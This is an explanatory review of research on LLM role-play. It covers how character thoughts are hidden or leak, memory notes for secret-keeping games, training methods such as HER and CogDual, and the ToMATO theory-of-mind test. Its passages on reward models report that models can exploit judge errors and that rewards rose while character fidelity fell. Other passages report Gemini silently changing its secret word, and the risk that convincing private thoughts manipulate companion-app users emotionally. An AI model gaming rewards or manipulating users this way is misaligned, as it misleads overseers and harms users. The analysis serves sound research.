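When the closing bracket is missing, the looser rule finds no complete pair and deletes nothing, so Liam's thought stays in Ethan's copy. Ethan's reply may draw on it, and every later turn builds on that reply. The program that turns conversations into questions discards the whole conversation if any turn fails the strict pattern. This seems right, since removing one turn would not undo its influence on the others. In a live conversation, it is better to check each turn against the strict pattern immediately and regenerate it if it fails.

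The looser rule can also delete too much. If Liam says "Let me look at your finances (if you like)", the last closing bracket is inside his speech, so Ethan receives almost nothing.

When a model writes a gesture where a thought should be, the error is harder to catch because the format is correct. Shinoda and colleagues' prefills make this unlikely, since a passage that starts with "I feel" will rarely describe leaning forward. Separate symbols for actions also help if the model uses them correctly. Liu and colleagues print several versions of a scene in which a mother comforts her son Bart after nobody comes to his Christmas ball. In one version, the model puts her pointing at the Christmas tree in square brackets, so Bart would not see it. A model without Liu and colleagues' method makes the opposite mistake, describing her heavy heart and her attempt to keep up a facade in round brackets,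 which Bart can read. Even a parser that works perfectly would reveal the facade to him.

No pattern can catch the last output in the table. It may not be a mistake, because a worried friend may well decide to say so. It is a problem only if the character had a reason to keep the thought private, and a person or another model has to read the scene to decide that.

### Who sees what

Separating a character's thoughts from its speech only helps if the software then shows each to the right people. Besides the two characters, a judge may score or label the conversation, and a reader may see the finished result. The table compares Shinoda and colleagues' ToMATO dataset with CoSER's simulated scenes.

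| | ToMATO | CoSER |
|---|---|---|
| The character | Own goal, personality and thoughts, and everyone's spoken lines | Own motivation and thoughts, everyone's profiles, and everyone's speech and actions |
| The other characters | The character's name, age, job and spoken lines | The character's profile, speech and actions |
| The judge | Both characters' thoughts, in order to decide whether a belief is false | Speech and actions without thoughts, plus the original scene from the book |
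| The reader | Spoken lines, with thoughts appearing only as possible answers to questions | Everything, including thoughts, in the published dialogues |

The judges see the characters' thoughts in ToMATO but not in CoSER, because they have different jobs. In ToMATO, three human annotators and GPT-4o mini decide whether one character has misread the other, so they need both characters' thoughts. In CoSER, GPT-4o looks for flaws in the acting. Wang and colleagues remove the thoughts before scoring because GPT-4o might otherwise give credit for a subtle feeling that never showed in anything the character said or did.

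A judge who cannot see the thoughts cannot tell when one leaks. If Liam responds to something Ethan only thought, the judge may mistake the leak for a perceptive guess and could give a higher score because of it. Someone who can see the private text therefore has to check for leaks separately.

### How thoughts leak

Thoughts can leak even when parsing works. Some programs keep a single transcript for all characters and add each full turn to it, so every character sees the others' thoughts. Shinoda and colleagues' code keeps separate histories, but it has a setting that turns off the deletion of thoughts. They compared conversations with hidden and visible thoughts, and hiding them tended to make false beliefs more common. Anyone who reuses the code and turns this setting on by accident will let the characters see each other's thoughts. If the software shortens long conversations by summarizing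 the full transcript, the summary can also reveal a secret in new words, without the brackets that marked it as a thought.

Leakage into another character's input is the easier kind to find. If the software saves the exact input to every call, a researcher can search Liam's inputs for each of Ethan's thoughts. Putting a made-up word into a thought makes the search simpler and often also reveals when a summary has included that thought by mistake. For a stricter check, the researcher can change Ethan's thought, keep his spoken line the same and rebuild Liam's next input. The new input should be identical to the old one, and any difference means that private information leaked.

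A program can check whether a character's thoughts have slipped into its speech by counting the word sequences that the two share. This finds copies but not paraphrases, which a second model has to find by comparing meanings.

In the same kind of comparison, a match between two characters' thoughts can be a warning sign. Liu and colleagues print a scene that GPT-4o generated from the fantasy novel *The Dragon Reborn*, in which a village has just fought off an attack. Perrin, who leads the villagers, thinks, "I'm terrified, but I must appear strong." Three turns later, his companion Faile has the same thought, word for word, although she should not have been able to read his.

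This may be a leak, or GPT-4o may have used the same stock phrase twice because it played both characters and gave them the same frightening situation. Other models' versions of the scene contain similar ideas. In one, Perrin tells himself to project strength, and in another, Faile tells herself to be strong for him. The models also repeat things that are not private. In one version, two other characters, Verin and Tomas, say the same two sentences one after the other, which requires no leak because everyone can hear speech.

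The researcher can't tell from the printed scene whether the software leaked Perrin's thought to Faile, but could check Faile's saved input. If the thought is there, the software leaked it. If not, the researcher could rerun her turn fifty times and count how often the sentence appears again.

### What happens to a thought after its turn

A character's own thoughts can also disappear from its input. In Shinoda and colleagues' published formula, the history that each character receives contains only spoken lines. If the formula is taken literally, Ethan forgets every thought as soon as he has spoken. If he decided in the second exchange that Liam was annoyed with him, he could recover that opinion in the third only from what he had said aloud.

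The released code instead adds Ethan's full output, including the bracketed thought, to his own history after his turn. It then deletes the thought and adds the spoken line to Liam's history. By the third exchange, Ethan's input therefore contains his two earlier thoughts as well as the spoken lines, while Liam's input contains neither thought.

The code also helps explain the instruction to vary the thoughts, since a model that could not see its earlier thoughts would have no way to avoid repeating them. But because the model does see them, the thoughts in one conversation are not independent samples of what a character might think. Ethan's later thoughts may build on his earlier ones or move away from them.

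Separate histories also avoid the errors that Claude Fable 5.2 can return when earlier turns are edited, because the software deletes the thought only from the copy it sends to the other character.

### Why a character cannot keep a secret it has not stored

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) uses Hangman, a game with a single clear secret, to measure how much a model loses when its private text disappears. The host thinks of a word and shows a blank for each letter. The player guesses letters, and the host fills in the ones that are in the word. A language model can easily produce text that looks like hosting, but it hosts properly only if all its answers fit one word that it chose at the start.

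Baldelli and colleagues tried the game on three commercial chatbots in November 2025. In a summary of its reasoning, Gemini 3 chose GALAXY as its secret word. When the player asked whether the word contained an A, the next summary gave the word as JUNGLE, and Gemini answered no. It no longer had its reasoning from the first turn, so it had picked another six-letter word. ChatGPT and Claude also played along. When the player asked them to be honest, all three admitted that they had no stored word. These are single demonstrations with models that are now a year old, and services differ in how much reasoning they keep between turns.

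The general argument concerns what Baldelli and colleagues call a public-only chat agent. Its reply y depends only on the public conversation so far, H, and the latest message, x:

y ~ π(y | H, x)

The rules of the game require a reply, R(s, H, x), that also depends on the secret s. Baldelli and colleagues prove that a public-only agent cannot guarantee both that the conversation leaves the secret undetermined and that every reply fits one fixed secret. The proof can use Gemini's two words.

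1. The conversation so far shows six blanks, so both GALAXY and JUNGLE are still possible.
2. The player asks whether there is an A. The correct answer is yes if the secret is GALAXY and no if it is JUNGLE.
3. The agent receives the same H and the same x in both cases, so it says yes with the same probability, p, whichever word is the secret.
4. To be certain of a correct answer, it needs p = 1 for GALAXY and p = 0 for JUNGLE. No single value of p satisfies both.

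Choosing at random does not help, since an agent with p = 0.5 is wrong half the time with either word. The agent could write the secret into the conversation, but then the player would know it.

The proof shows slightly less than the theorem's wording suggests, because it rules out only agents that must handle more than one possible secret. An agent that always plays as though its word were PLANET receives no private information, yet it answers every question consistently and keeps the word secret from a first-time player. The case with several secrets is still the one that matters, since a host or character that always has the same secret is not much use. But the exception helps to explain some of the scores below, because real models choose some words more often than others.

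The theorem applies to secrets that the model makes up during the conversation, such as the object in Shanahan and colleagues' game of 20 questions, or a private decision by Ethan never to ask Liam for money. By contrast, if Ethan's system prompt says that he is in debt, he cannot forget it, because the prompt is present on every turn.

### The forked-dialogue test

A model that guesses well can hide for a long time that it has no secret word, so Baldelli and colleagues test several continuations of each game. A simple program plays against the model for four turns, and the researchers then copy the conversation. In one copy, they ask the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they ask a yes-or-no question about whether the secret is a particular word. The five candidates are the revealed word and four others that fit all the letters and blanks so far. The model passes if it says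 yes to the word it revealed and no to the rest.

They ran the same test on a diagnosis game, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a medical trainee asks about symptoms. They ran each combination of model, game and memory design 50 times.

A model without a secret will sometimes pass by luck. If it answers yes to each candidate independently with probability q, it passes with probability q(1 − q)⁴. This probability is at most about 8 percent, when q is 0.2, so scores around that level are no evidence of a stored secret.

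The model can fail by saying yes to the revealed word and to others as well, saying yes only to a different word, or saying no to everything. It can also name the secret in public before anyone asks for it, which Baldelli and colleagues count as leakage. They detect leakage by searching the conversation for the secret, which works for a single word but could miss an abbreviation or a broad hint.

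### Three places to keep private text

The most direct solution is to keep all the model's reasoning traces in its input. Baldelli and colleagues call this private chain-of-thought and expected it to give the best possible scores but use many tokens.

Their own designs replace the traces with a short private note in three parts: goals and plans, facts, and active notes. In one game, the note kept by GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, contained its secret word, "planet", the five remaining lives, and the letters guessed so far with their positions. The model receives the note as input on every turn, and the player never sees it.

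In Baldelli and colleagues' autonomous version, the model decides when to change the note. In the workflow version, a separate model call updates the note after every reply. That call reads the old note, the conversation, the reply and the private reasoning behind it, so it can save a word the model has just thought of. Baldelli and colleagues also tried several ways of editing the note, from rewriting all of it to changing single lines.

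For comparison, they tested four existing memory systems (Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS), which save facts from a conversation and retrieve the relevant ones later. The table shows the percentage of games in which each design passed. For the two private-note designs, it gives the results for rewriting the whole note.

| | No memory | Four existing memory systems | All reasoning kept | Note, model decides | Note, updated every turn |
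|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hangman** | | | | | |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 0–6 | 94 | 50 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 6–14 | 82 | 72 | 98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 2–6 | 94 | 12 | 92 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 2–8 | 98 | 78 | 100 |
| **Diagnosis** | | | | | |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 0–4 | 66 | 46 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 2–50 | 54 | 50 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12 | 8–20 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 14 | 6–28 | 82 | 26 | 56 |

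### What a saved note restores

In Hangman, models without memory scored at about chance, while models with a note updated every turn scored between 76 and 100 percent. Those games stopped after four turns. Baldelli and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-OSS 120B, stopping after two, four, six or eight turns, and the result held at every length. The model scored 96 to 98 percent with the updated note and 8 to 18 percent without memory.

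The existing memory systems did no better at Hangman than having no memory, and their saved notes show why. Mem0, for example, had recorded that the player wanted to guess the letter H and had asked for six lives, but not the secret, which had never appeared in the public conversation. The workflow's updating call, by contrast, reads the model's private reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that private text has to be saved, but not that these systems would fail if they were given that text.

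Baldelli and colleagues write that the existing systems perform no better than the plain model, but in the diagnosis test, GPT-OSS 120B passed 50 percent of the time with Mem0 and 26 percent without memory. The model's preference for certain answers may explain part of this difference. When asked to reveal its illness, it named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, more often than any other. A model that picks sarcoidosis anew in each copy of the conversation will look as if it had remembered it. To rule this out, the researchers could have assigned a random illness at the start and tested whether the model kept to it.

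Keeping all the reasoning can do worse than keeping only the short note. On diagnosis with GPT-OSS 120B, full reasoning scored 54 percent and the note scored 96. One possible reason is that a long trace includes many illnesses the model considered and rejected, while the note names only one. Smaller gaps are less reliable, because with 50 games a score near the middle of the range has a standard error of about seven percentage points. In Hangman, full reasoning scored 82 percent at first but at least 94 in the repeat test, so it was probably no worse than the note there.

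### Where a saved note still fails

Giving a model a note doesn't help if nothing updates it. Qwen3 32B passed 92 percent of Hangman games when a separate call updated the note every turn, but 12 percent when the model had to decide what to save. Someone building a character should therefore not rely on the model playing it to save what matters.

A well-kept note does not stop the model from revealing its contents. On diagnosis, Qwen3 32B scored 20 percent or less with every design, and its most common failure was to name the illness in public. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness and openness makes the model less likely to keep a secret, though they did not test this. The note also puts the secret in front of the model on every turn, which gives it more chances to reveal it.

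Hangman is also simpler than a character's inner life. The word must never change, while Ethan's opinion of Liam should change if Liam does something unexpected. A note that preserved his first impression too faithfully would make him stubborn and would prolong any misreading. The call that updates the note has to distinguish Ethan changing his mind from the model losing track of what he thought, and no score in this experiment measures whether it does.

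The forked test could still work for characters with some changes. After the third exchange, a researcher could copy the conversation and ask Ethan in private what he thinks Liam feels. In other copies, the researcher could ask about rival thoughts that fit the same spoken lines. Ethan can believe that Liam is both concerned and annoyed, so the test should demand a yes to only one thought if the thoughts contradict each other, for instance that Liam is glad to help and that he is helping only out of duty.

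### What it costs

The private notes usually took up fewer than 100 tokens. Keeping all the reasoning took roughly ten times as much space, and the amount grew with every turn. If each trace has r tokens, the input on turn n contains (n − 1)r tokens of old reasoning. Over a conversation of N turns, the model reads a total of

r × N(N − 1) / 2

tokens of it, so doubling the length of the conversation roughly quadruples this cost.

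In this comparison, Baldelli and colleagues counted only the private text in the model's input. They left out the extra call that the workflow version makes for the note on every turn. That call has to process the conversation and the latest reasoning, so in a short conversation it can easily use more tokens than the old traces would have.

One-sentence character thoughts are much shorter than reasoning traces. In one of Shinoda and colleagues' conversations, Ethan's six earlier thoughts, at about 30 tokens each, would add only about 180 tokens to his last turn. Leaving them all in his history, as the released code does, takes less compute than a separate call to summarise them. A summary note becomes worthwhile when a character reasons at length before speaking or when a story runs for hundreds of turns.

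## Training models to write a character's thoughts

Prompting relies on a model's learned behavior, which in a reasoning model can make it harder to elicit a character's thoughts. Developers train these models to work through problems in a reasoning trace before they answer, so when one plays a character, it tends to plan the reply as an assistant would instead of thinking as the character.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in Character*, name two faults that result. In attention diversion, the model focuses on the task and neglects its role. In style drift, the trace is orderly and formal where the character's thinking would be emotional or abrupt. For example, a model playing Ethan might list the pros and cons of letting Liam see his accounts. Leaving Ethan's pride off the list would be attention diversion, while including it as the third item under "risks" would be style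 drift.

### Role-Aware Reasoning

Tang and colleagues' remedy, Role-Aware Reasoning, has two parts. The first, Role Identity Activation, addresses attention diversion. A large reasoning model receives a first-person template that opens with the character's name and profile, then fills in what the character feels, wants, and plans to say, and what the character's experience and views suggest. They collected these traces and replies for scenes with 95 film and television characters, and fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to make each token of these example outputs more probable.

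Reasoning Style Optimization deals with style drift. The large model writes two traces for a scene, one in a factual style and one in a vivid style. The factual trace is the good example for scenes that call for analysis, and the vivid trace is the good example for emotional scenes, with the other trace as the bad example in each case. Training then raises the probability of the good trace relative to the bad one. The two traces may differ less than this suggests, because the published style prompts overlap heavily and both include "vivid and imaginative" as an option.

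The table gives average scores on CharacterBench, an automatically scored test of role-play.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained on role-play without reasoning | 3.19 |
| Trained on ordinary reasoning traces | 3.57 |
| The same model, made to skip the trace | 3.49 |
| The same model, made to think for longer | 3.05 |
| Role-Aware Reasoning | 3.69 |
| Role-Aware Reasoning without the identity step | 3.49 |
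| Role-Aware Reasoning without the style step | 3.60 |

Both steps help, but forcing the model to think for longer does harm. The third row best shows how much the thoughts contribute. Training on ordinary traces raised the score by 0.38, and 0.30 of that remained when the model wrote no trace. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning to imitate the larger model's replies rather than from thinking before each one. Tang and colleagues did not report the same check for their own method.

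GPT-4o also graded the traces. Relevance to the character rose from 3.54 with ordinary traces to 3.83 with Role-Aware Reasoning, on a scale of 1 to 5. Effectiveness, meaning how well the trace leads to the reply, rose from 3.84 to 3.92. GPT-4o graded effectiveness by reading the trace and the reply together, so a trace that suits the reply scores well whether or not the role-playing model used it to write the reply.

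### Learning from novels

CoSER, the collection of scenes from 771 books, is another source of characters' thoughts. Its 29,798 conversations involve 17,966 characters, with speech, actions and thoughts marked separately. Wang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract the scenes from the books. They report that the speech always comes from the original dialogue, whereas Claude could take a thought from the text or infer it from the context.

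Claude probably inferred characters' thoughts often. *HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later project built on CoSER's conversations, prints an extraction prompt that is probably the one CoSER used. The prompt requires every message to begin with a thought, so Claude had to supply one wherever the book's author had not. It also tells the model to create dialogue when a plot contains no explicit conversation, which seems to conflict with the claim that speech always comes from the book. The message format doesn't distinguish the author's thoughts from inferred ones, so a model trained on this data learns from both.

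Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on 90 percent of the books. Each training example covers one character in one scene. The model receives the scenario, the profiles and the other characters' messages, and learns to reproduce that character's messages. Some examples include the thoughts and others omit them, so the trained models can play a scene with or without them. For comparison, the researchers also trained versions only on examples without thoughts.

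| | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with thoughts, writes them | 56.45 | 59.06 |
| Trained with thoughts, does not write them | 54.65 | 57.32 |
| Trained without thoughts, writes them | 54.25 | 56.04 |
| Trained without thoughts, does not write them | 54.38 | 55.34 |

These are average scores out of 100 from GPT-4o, which did not see the thoughts, so writing thoughts could raise a score only by changing what the characters said and did. For models trained with thoughts, writing them added about 1.8 points at both sizes. Models without CoSER training also scored lower when they could not write thoughts, GPT-4o by about 3 points and Qwen2 72B by about 5.

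Training on thoughts seems to help the larger model even when it doesn't write them. The 70B model trained on thoughts scored 2 points higher than the version trained without them when neither wrote thoughts. The 8B model gained only 0.3, which is within the variation between runs. On LifeChoice, where a model has to pick the decision that a character made in the book, training with thoughts helped the smaller model instead. It raised the 8B model's accuracy from 59.9 to 69.5 percent and hardly changed the 70B model's.

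This is good evidence that thoughts can improve role-play, but not that their content is responsible, since any relevant text before the reply might help. A useful control would replace each thought with a note of the same length about the plot.

### A plan for the model and a thought for the character

Role-Aware Reasoning makes the model's reasoning sound like the character. Du and colleagues object that this merges two jobs, and their HER models write two separate texts. The plan is a reasoning trace in the third person about how to portray the character. The character thought is in the first person and belongs to the scene. If x is the input, s the plan and y the character's turn, the model writes them in this order:

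s ~ π(s | x)

y ~ π(y | x, s)

The turn y can mix thoughts, actions and speech in any order. The plan averages 580 tokens, and the software discards it before the next turn. Other characters never receive the plan or the thoughts, but an application can show the thoughts to the user.

In a printed example from *Pride and Prejudice*, the model plans what Elizabeth will say before it writes her private thought. Mr. Bennet has called her to his study and asks whether recent events have troubled her. In its plan, the model describes her as relieved and anxious, and decides that she should look composed. It rejects "I am fine, Father" as too dismissive and a second answer as too vulnerable, then settles on a third, in which she says that she can manage and asks about his letter. The model then writes her private thought, that she cannot let him see how anxious she is, followed by the answer it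 chose in the plan.

The model planned both the character's thought and the line that follows it before writing the thought. The plan even called for the thought to reflect on relief and worry. If any text in this example explains the line, it is the plan. Readers of the finished scene never see the plan, so they will naturally take the thought as the reason for the line.

The separation is also imperfect. Du and colleagues require the plan to stay in the third person, but this one switches to Elizabeth's first person with "I refused to promise not to marry Darcy".

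### HER's three-stage data pipeline

Novels don't contain plans for portraying their characters, and Du and colleagues found the characters' thoughts in CoSER short and shallow. They therefore had a stronger commercial model, the teacher, write both plans and thoughts for 29,081 CoSER conversations.

In the first stage, the teacher expands the character thoughts. One example in its prompt turns "I need to help him" into a thought about how dejected the man looks and how to comfort him, and adds a second thought after the character sits down. The prompt forbids mind-reading, so a character may guess from a trembling voice that someone is nervous but may not just know it. The teacher also revises the actions and speech to fit the new thoughts, so the finished data doesn't always keep the author's dialogue.

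The teacher then varies the order of the parts, because three quarters of the turns followed the order thought, action, speech. During later training, a single order came to account for 96 percent of the model's outputs without this variation, compared with 49 percent with it.

The second stage produces the plans. The teacher first drafts a plan from only the conversation so far. This draft can easily miss what the character does next, so the teacher rewrites it with the true next turn in view. If the draft had Elizabeth confess her worries and the book has her hide them, the new plan explains why she should hide them. The rewriting prompt requires the plan to lead logically to the turn. Once trained, the model has to write its plans without seeing the next turn.

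In the third stage, the teacher checks the character's profile and the scenario against the novel, adding facts that the new thoughts rely on and removing unsupported details. In Du and colleagues' example of a failure, the added background is an abusive childhood that neither the dialogue nor the novel supports. In the correct version, the character flinches at loud noises, and the added background makes him a veteran because the novel mentions that the war had left its mark on him. This stage makes the data more coherent, but the thoughts then fit the profile partly because the teacher adjusted the profile to suit them.

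### The reward model and reinforcement learning

After fine-tuning the model on this data, Du and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. A reply from Elizabeth has no correct version to check it against, so the researchers trained another model to judge which outputs were better.

They began with about 316,000 pairs of role-play replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better. A language model proposed reasons for each preference. Clustering and editing by experts reduced these to 51 principles, on matters such as consistent motivation, emotional depth and plot. The judge picks the principles that matter in the scene, compares two replies on each, and names a winner or a tie. In one test, choosing principles for each scene raised agreement with human experts from 60 to 86 percent.

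The teacher that labelled the judge's training data agreed with the consensus of two experts about 80 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 84 percent of the time. The trained judge was right on 74 percent of 800 test pairs. The judge is accurate enough to guide training, but a model can learn to exploit its errors.

For each scene, the role-playing model writes eight replies. The judge compares each with a reply from a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model and gives a reward r of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The training method, GRPO, then turns each reward into an advantage A:

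A = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation)

If five replies win and three lose, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.97. Each winner gets an advantage of 0.77 and each loser −1.29. Training makes the winning texts more probable and the losing ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers.

The judge reads the character's thoughts, actions and speech, but not the plan. The model can therefore earn reward by writing thoughts that appeal to the judge, but a plan can increase the reward only by leading to a better turn.

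### Separating the plan's effect from the thoughts'

Du and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on CoSER's scenes.

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 22.86 |
| Fine-tuned, without plans | 48.64 |
| Fine-tuned, with plans | 50.92 |
| Fine-tuned with plans, then reinforcement learning | 53.12 |

On a second benchmark, which uses 100-turn conversations, the score rose from 50.76 before training to 58.44 after fine-tuning and 65.73 after reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues describe the overall gains as 30 and 15 percent, but they are percentage points.

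Fine-tuning without plans accounted for almost 26 of the 30 points gained on CoSER's scenes. Planning and reinforcement learning each added a little over 2 points. The planning gain was largest for fidelity to the character, at 3.2 points.

This comparison cannot show what the character thoughts contribute, because every trained version wrote them. The best evidence on that is still the CoSER experiment, where writing thoughts raised scores by about 2 points. The two effects look similar in size but cannot be compared directly, because they were scored by different judges. Du and colleagues used a large Qwen model as the judge, and it gave CoSER's 70B model only 36 points, compared with 59 from GPT-4o in the original work. Their judge also read the character thoughts, so a model could raise its score by writing more impressive thoughts while saying much the same things aloud.

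### Rewarding a thought for predicting the author's line

CogDual uses no judge during training. Its single trace has the structured fields described earlier, which cover the situation and the character's own state.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write the training traces, half in the first person and half in the third. The prompt included the character's true next turn, so GPT-4o had access to the outcome, as the writer did in HER. GPT-4o then filtered out traces that contradicted that turn. One rejected trace had Claire intending to hinder Jamie, although in the book she goes on to support him. After filtering, 17,762 examples remained.

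In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes a trace c without seeing the author's next turn d, which has n tokens. The main reward measures how much the trace helps the model to predict that turn:

G = (π(d | x, c) / π(d | x))^(1/n)

If the trace raises the typical probability of each token from 0.20 to 0.25, G is 1.25. A value below 1 means the trace made the author's words harder to predict. A second reward measures how close in meaning the model's own reply is to the author's. It compares the activations that a frozen copy of the model computes for the two texts, so the reply can earn reward without using the same words.

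On CoSER's scenes, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.85 before training, 55.44 after fine-tuning and 56.97 after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tried five ways of weighting the rewards in reinforcement learning, and three of them left the average score below the fine-tuned model's.

Liu and colleagues also compared CogDual with a model trained on the same number of long, general-purpose reasoning traces from GPT-4o. GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored that model slightly higher than one trained on the plain CoSER data, 52.2 to 51.2. Five human readers who knew the characters disagreed. They read 50 scenes and chose the best of five versions on each of four qualities. The general-purpose reasoner won 9 percent of these choices, the plain CoSER model 27 percent and the full CogDual model 31 percent. Two other AI judges also scored the general-purpose reasoner well below the CoSER model. GPT-4o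 may have favored text that resembled its own, and a project that used it as the only judge would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which kind of thinking helps.

### Why a better score does not make a thought faithful

In the training data for HER and CogDual, the character's action came first, and a teacher model wrote the reasoning afterwards. Du and colleagues acknowledge that several motives could justify the same turn. The teacher picks one that reads well but cannot know which one, if any, the author had in mind. Like the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, it explains someone else's behavior from a description. Fine-tuning on thousands of these explanations teaches a model what a good explanation looks like.

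The trained model's thoughts may still affect what the character says. In the training examples, the thoughts usually come before the speech and fit it, so the model learns to write lines that follow from the thoughts. CogDual's main reward strengthens this link, because it is higher when a trace makes the author's line more probable. But a trace could do that just by containing a draft of the line. A thought could also fit the line because an earlier plan determined both, as Elizabeth's case shows. To find out whether a thought affects the line, researchers have to change the thought and see what happens to the line.

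A judge's reward also can't show whether a written thought reflects why the model replied as it did, because the reward depends only on the text the judge reads. Suppose two models playing Ethan refuse Liam's money, one because its profile calls Ethan proud and the other because refusals are common in scenes like this. If both write "I can't bear to owe him again" before the same refusal, they get the same reward, although the thought describes the first model's reason better than the second's. In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask the judge to check whether the thought and the reply are consistent, but this check still compares one piece of text with another.

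Judges can also judge plausibility poorly. During training, Xu and colleagues repeatedly saw rewards rise while the models kept writing thoughts that could belong to almost anyone. With a reasoning template and ordinary GRPO, Qwen2.5 7B's average score on CoSER's scenes rose from 41.3 to 45.8, but its score for fidelity to the character fell from 37.4 to 34.5.

Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the way GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage, so a stock phrase in a winning reply gains as much as a telling one. Their solution measures how much the character's profile affects each token:

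sₜ = H(without profile) − H(with profile)

H is the entropy of the model's prediction at token t, a measure of how uncertain the model is. When the profile changes the uncertainty a lot in either direction, the token gets extra weight in a winning reply and a smaller penalty in a losing one. This weighting brought the fidelity score back to 37.5, about where it had started, and the average to 47.7. A version of the same model fine-tuned on CoSER's data still did better, at 49.0. *Character-R1* (2026) instead builds its rewards from verifiable checks.

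In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned models to play characters whose beliefs conflict with the modern consensus. The training changed what the models said, but their internal representation of what is true changed little.

### Why designers want convincing thoughts anyway

For many products, none of this is a defect. Du and colleagues have in mind companion apps, interactive stories and games, where users can read the character's thoughts as part of the story. They argue that users care about exactly these thoughts, and that a reward model cannot improve them if they stay hidden in the planning. Readers want Elizabeth's anxiety to suit her and the moment, whether or not Jane Austen felt anxious when she wrote it, so a judge is right to reward feelings that suit the character and the scene.

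Separating the plan from the character's thought also suits this purpose. The model can do practical work in the plan, such as tracking the scene and comparing drafts, so the thought can be pure fiction.

Readers may mistake a character's fictional thoughts for reports of the model's own mental states. Du and colleagues warn that more convincing characters could be used to manipulate people emotionally. In a companion app, a private thought such as "I was hoping she would write tonight" may persuade a user more than the same words spoken aloud, because people expect private thoughts to be sincere. HER's training would reward that sentence for suiting the character, even if nothing in the model corresponded to hoping.

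## Turning private thoughts into questions with checkable answers

A test of theory of mind needs questions with known answers, but ordinary conversations leave no record of what the speakers were thinking. In role-played conversations, the model writes down each character's thought before the character speaks. Shinoda and colleagues used these thoughts as the correct answers in ToMATO, a multiple-choice test.

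### One right answer and three from other moments

The test-taker reads all the spoken lines of a conversation and then a question about one of them. A first-order question might be about how Liam feels when he says a certain line, and a second-order question about how Ethan thinks Liam feels. The right answer is the thought the model wrote just before that line. The three wrong answers are drawn at random from the six thoughts it wrote for the same character at other turns.

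Shinoda and colleagues reused thoughts from other questions as wrong answers, because wrong answers written for the purpose are often easy to spot, for instance by being shorter than the right one. Reusing thoughts largely prevents this. Each thought is the right answer to one question and a candidate wrong answer for six others. Each question uses three of its six candidates, so a thought appears as a wrong answer 6 × 3/6 = 3 times on average. Before any filtering, an answer containing a given word or phrase is therefore right about one time in four, so choosing by wording is no better than guessing.

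In the published example, Ethan tells Liam that he doesn't want to be a burden, and the question asks how Ethan thinks Liam feels. In shortened form, the options are that Liam is:

- A: concerned and keen to help, but perhaps worried about getting involved
- B: determined and serious, and taking charge
- C: concerned and annoyed, and exasperated that Ethan did not come to him sooner
- D: warm, and happy to be able to help

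The right answer is C, but Liam has just told Ethan that he can't sort this out alone and needs a plan, which supports B at least as well. The best evidence for C is the next line, where Liam tells Ethan to stop being so stubborn and come to him sooner next time. The model wrote Ethan's thought without access to that line, but the test-taker has the whole transcript.

Hindsight can also mislead a model. Option A is the right answer to a different question, about Ethan's earlier claim that everything is fine. In an example from "Sally's Shoes" by Shinoda and colleagues, Llama 3 8B reasons step by step about that earlier line but instead picks a thought in which Liam is pushing Ethan to open up. It cites Liam's remark that he can tell when something is bothering his friend, but Liam says this only after Ethan's line.

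A test-taker can answer other questions partly by elimination. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes one about how Liam feels when he makes that same remark. One option mentions amusement at Ethan's joke, and another mentions relief that Ethan is finally opening up. Ethan has not yet joked or opened up at that point, so a reader who follows the order of events can rule out both options without judging Liam's mood. ToMATO therefore partly tests whether a reader can match thoughts to the right moments in a conversation.

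### From 11,200 candidates to 5,401 questions

The 800 conversations gave 11,200 candidate questions, one for each thought. Shinoda and colleagues had three workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, read each conversation, and kept it only if a majority found it consistent and harmless. This removed 47 conversations and left 753.

Three workers also checked whether the intended answer to each question was the only correct option. A majority agreed that it was for 91.7 percent of the 11,200 candidates. GPT-4o mini made a similar check, and only questions that passed both checks stayed in the test. That left 2,676 first-order and 2,725 second-order questions.

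GPT-4o mini must have caused most of the loss. The two human checks removed at most about 1,600 candidates, so at least 9,600 were left for the model to judge. It therefore rejected at least 4,200 questions that people had accepted, or more than two in five. Some of these may really have had two good answers. GPT-4o mini may have been unable to follow others, and removing those would make the test easier for similar models.

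Approving an answer is also easier than finding it. GPT-4o mini had approved every intended answer, but when it later took the test, it chose the intended answer 73.5 percent of the time.

### Finding the false beliefs

Judges find false beliefs by comparing one character's thought with the other character's guess about it from the same exchange. They count partial misunderstandings too, such as when Ethan thinks Liam is worried and annoyed but Liam is only worried.

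At least two of three human judges found a misunderstanding in 49.8 percent of 4,438 second-order questions. Shinoda and colleagues again required GPT-4o mini to agree, and 806 of the final questions are labeled as involving a misunderstanding. Of these, 237 are about beliefs, 162 about knowledge, 158 about desires, 127 about emotions and 122 about intentions.

The right answer to a false-belief question about Ethan is what he thinks, even though he is mistaken. Someone who works out what Liam really feels and assumes Ethan knows it may choose the wrong option.

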